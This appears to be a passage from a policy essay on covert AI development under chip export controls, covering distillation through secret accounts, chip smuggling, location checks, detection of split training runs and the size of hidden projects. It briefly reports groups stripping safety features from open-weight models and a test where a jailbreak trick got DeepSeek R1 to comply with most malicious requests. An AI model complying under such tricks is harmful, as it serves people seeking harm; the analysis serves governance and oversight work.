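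Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, is a clear case of covert work by well-known companies. They collect the outputs through secret accounts but release the resulting models to the public. Chip inspections would not reveal these accounts, but an AI company might find them by watching for unusual use of its own service. Chip shortages make distillation more attractive, though any developer could save money by copying a better model.

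Small groups can do more with models whose weights are public, because they don't need accounts. They can specialise the models, improve them or remove their safety features. With eight H100s running for a year, a group could do about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, a forty-fourth of what DeepSeek used for V3. That is too little to train a rival to frontier models from scratch, but enough to change a released model substantially. Such groups are very hard to find from outside, although many publish their work. Chip controls did not create them, and they would probably be just as hard to find if chip sales were unrestricted.

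### What investigators can see

Satellite images reveal large sites, as Cottier and Bye's study of Huawei's Horinger data centre showed, but they rarely reveal who is using the chips or for what. Most known smuggling cases came to light through paperwork and people. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise. American reporters found close to 100 sellers in 2024 and spoke to 11 of them. A company that bought chips through a front company, without a dealer, would be harder to find this way.

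Trade statistics can also show signs of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because countries sometimes differ in how they record goods that pass through a third country.

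The reliability of a chip inspection depends on the inspector's access. Nvidia's count at Megaspeed exposed a gap of about 50,000 chips, but the Supermicro defendants allegedly passed audits with dummy servers. The $120 million order from the appliance maker was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, yet the chips are still counted in the estimates of smuggled compute. Even an inspector who finds the chips in place doesn't know where they will be a month later.

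Location checks could fill that gap. A server at a known place can send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of the server. Nvidia plans to require location checks from smaller cloud companies outside the United States but has not given a start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article cites an estimate that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best.

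That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. A smuggler can also disconnect a chip so that it never replies. This would be suspicious if the chip was supposed to be in use, but less so if its owner said it was still in a box. Huang testified that servers often wait in boxes for weeks or months. The checks also wouldn't cover Chinese-made chips.

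Cloud records could expose customers who split a training run to stay below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, concluded that providers could probably detect runs divided over time, runs divided among several accounts, and training disguised as other work. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, that these providers verify their customers' identities, and that they share records of large jobs with one another or a regulator. So far, providers share few of these records, and the method cannot catch a developer who trains on its own chips.

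Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They count a method as effective, even if evasion remains possible, when it forces the developer to take three years or more. By then, the frontier would have moved on.

Whistleblowers could reveal things that none of these methods can, such as the purpose of a training run. An exile group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, but Iraq's secret nuclear programme grew much larger than outsiders suspected. A large AI project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. Leaks are less likely where the state punishes informers severely, and even less likely if AI systems replace some of the researchers.

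### How large a secret project could be

Published work gives better estimates of what inspectors could find than of what anyone is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hidden sites become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The table shows what a site of that size, and other amounts of compute, could do in a year at 30% of top speed.

| Compute | H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Compared with Grok 4's training |
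|---|---|---|---|
| A small group's server | 8 | 7.5 × 10^22 | 1/6,700 |
| Limit in the November 2026 rule | 760 | 7 × 10^24 | 1/70 |
| ByteDance's rented chips in Norway | 4,500 | 4 × 10^25 | 1/12 |
| Hard-to-detect hidden site | 10,000 | 9 × 10^25 | 1/5 |
| Chips allegedly missing from Megaspeed | 111,000 | 1 × 10^27 | 2 |

A government could therefore plausibly hide a project that came close to California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP within a year. In China, the project would use less than 0.4% of the country's compute and about 12.5 megawatts of power before cooling. But if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the project would have only about a fiftieth of the compute of the largest run in December 2026. It could do much better by starting from a stolen or publicly released model.

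To get more compute, the government could build several hidden sites, but each one adds to the risk of discovery. Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of finding any one site in a year. If the discoveries are independent, inspectors would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of ten sites that year. One informer who knew about all ten could expose the whole project.

Instead of building a hidden site, a government could also run a secret project inside a large, well-known data centre that outsiders assume serves ordinary customers. Horinger has about eight times the compute of the hidden site in the table, and outsiders would probably not know if some of its chips were training a model for the army. Secrecy about a project's purpose is therefore a bigger problem than secrecy about its location, at least for countries that already have many chips. Military programmes would have good reasons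 for such secrecy even without any restriction, so only some secret military programmes would count as evidence for the prohibition hypothesis.

### Would hidden developers be less careful?

Belrose assumed that illegal laboratories would care less about safety than legal ones. This is plausible for people who knowingly break a safety law that applies to them, but much less plausible for a Chinese company that uses smuggled chips. That company is evading an American trade rule, not a safety standard, so its use of smuggled chips is weak evidence about how it tests its models.

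The available evidence is indirect. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a version of DeepSeek's R1, using a common trick for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. But DeepSeek is a well-known company that publishes its models, so the result cannot show the effect of secrecy. American officials also have an interest in making Chinese models look bad.

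Shortages could make developers less careful in a simpler way. A company that is months behind schedule might cut its testing to catch up, or use scarce compute for training instead of safety experiments. None of the reports on Moonshot or Z.AI describes this. A state programme might instead be very careful to keep control of its own system but care little about harm to other countries.

Secrecy can make accidents worse even when developers are careful. In 1979 a secret Soviet biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat for over a decade, which kept foreign scientists from learning what had gone wrong. Publicly known plants have had terrible accidents too, so one case isn't enough to conclude that secret plants have more. But a covert AI developer would face the same pressure to hide a failure. It would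 reveal its existence if it warned other laboratories about a dangerous behaviour in its model, or reported an incident within the 72 hours that New York will require.
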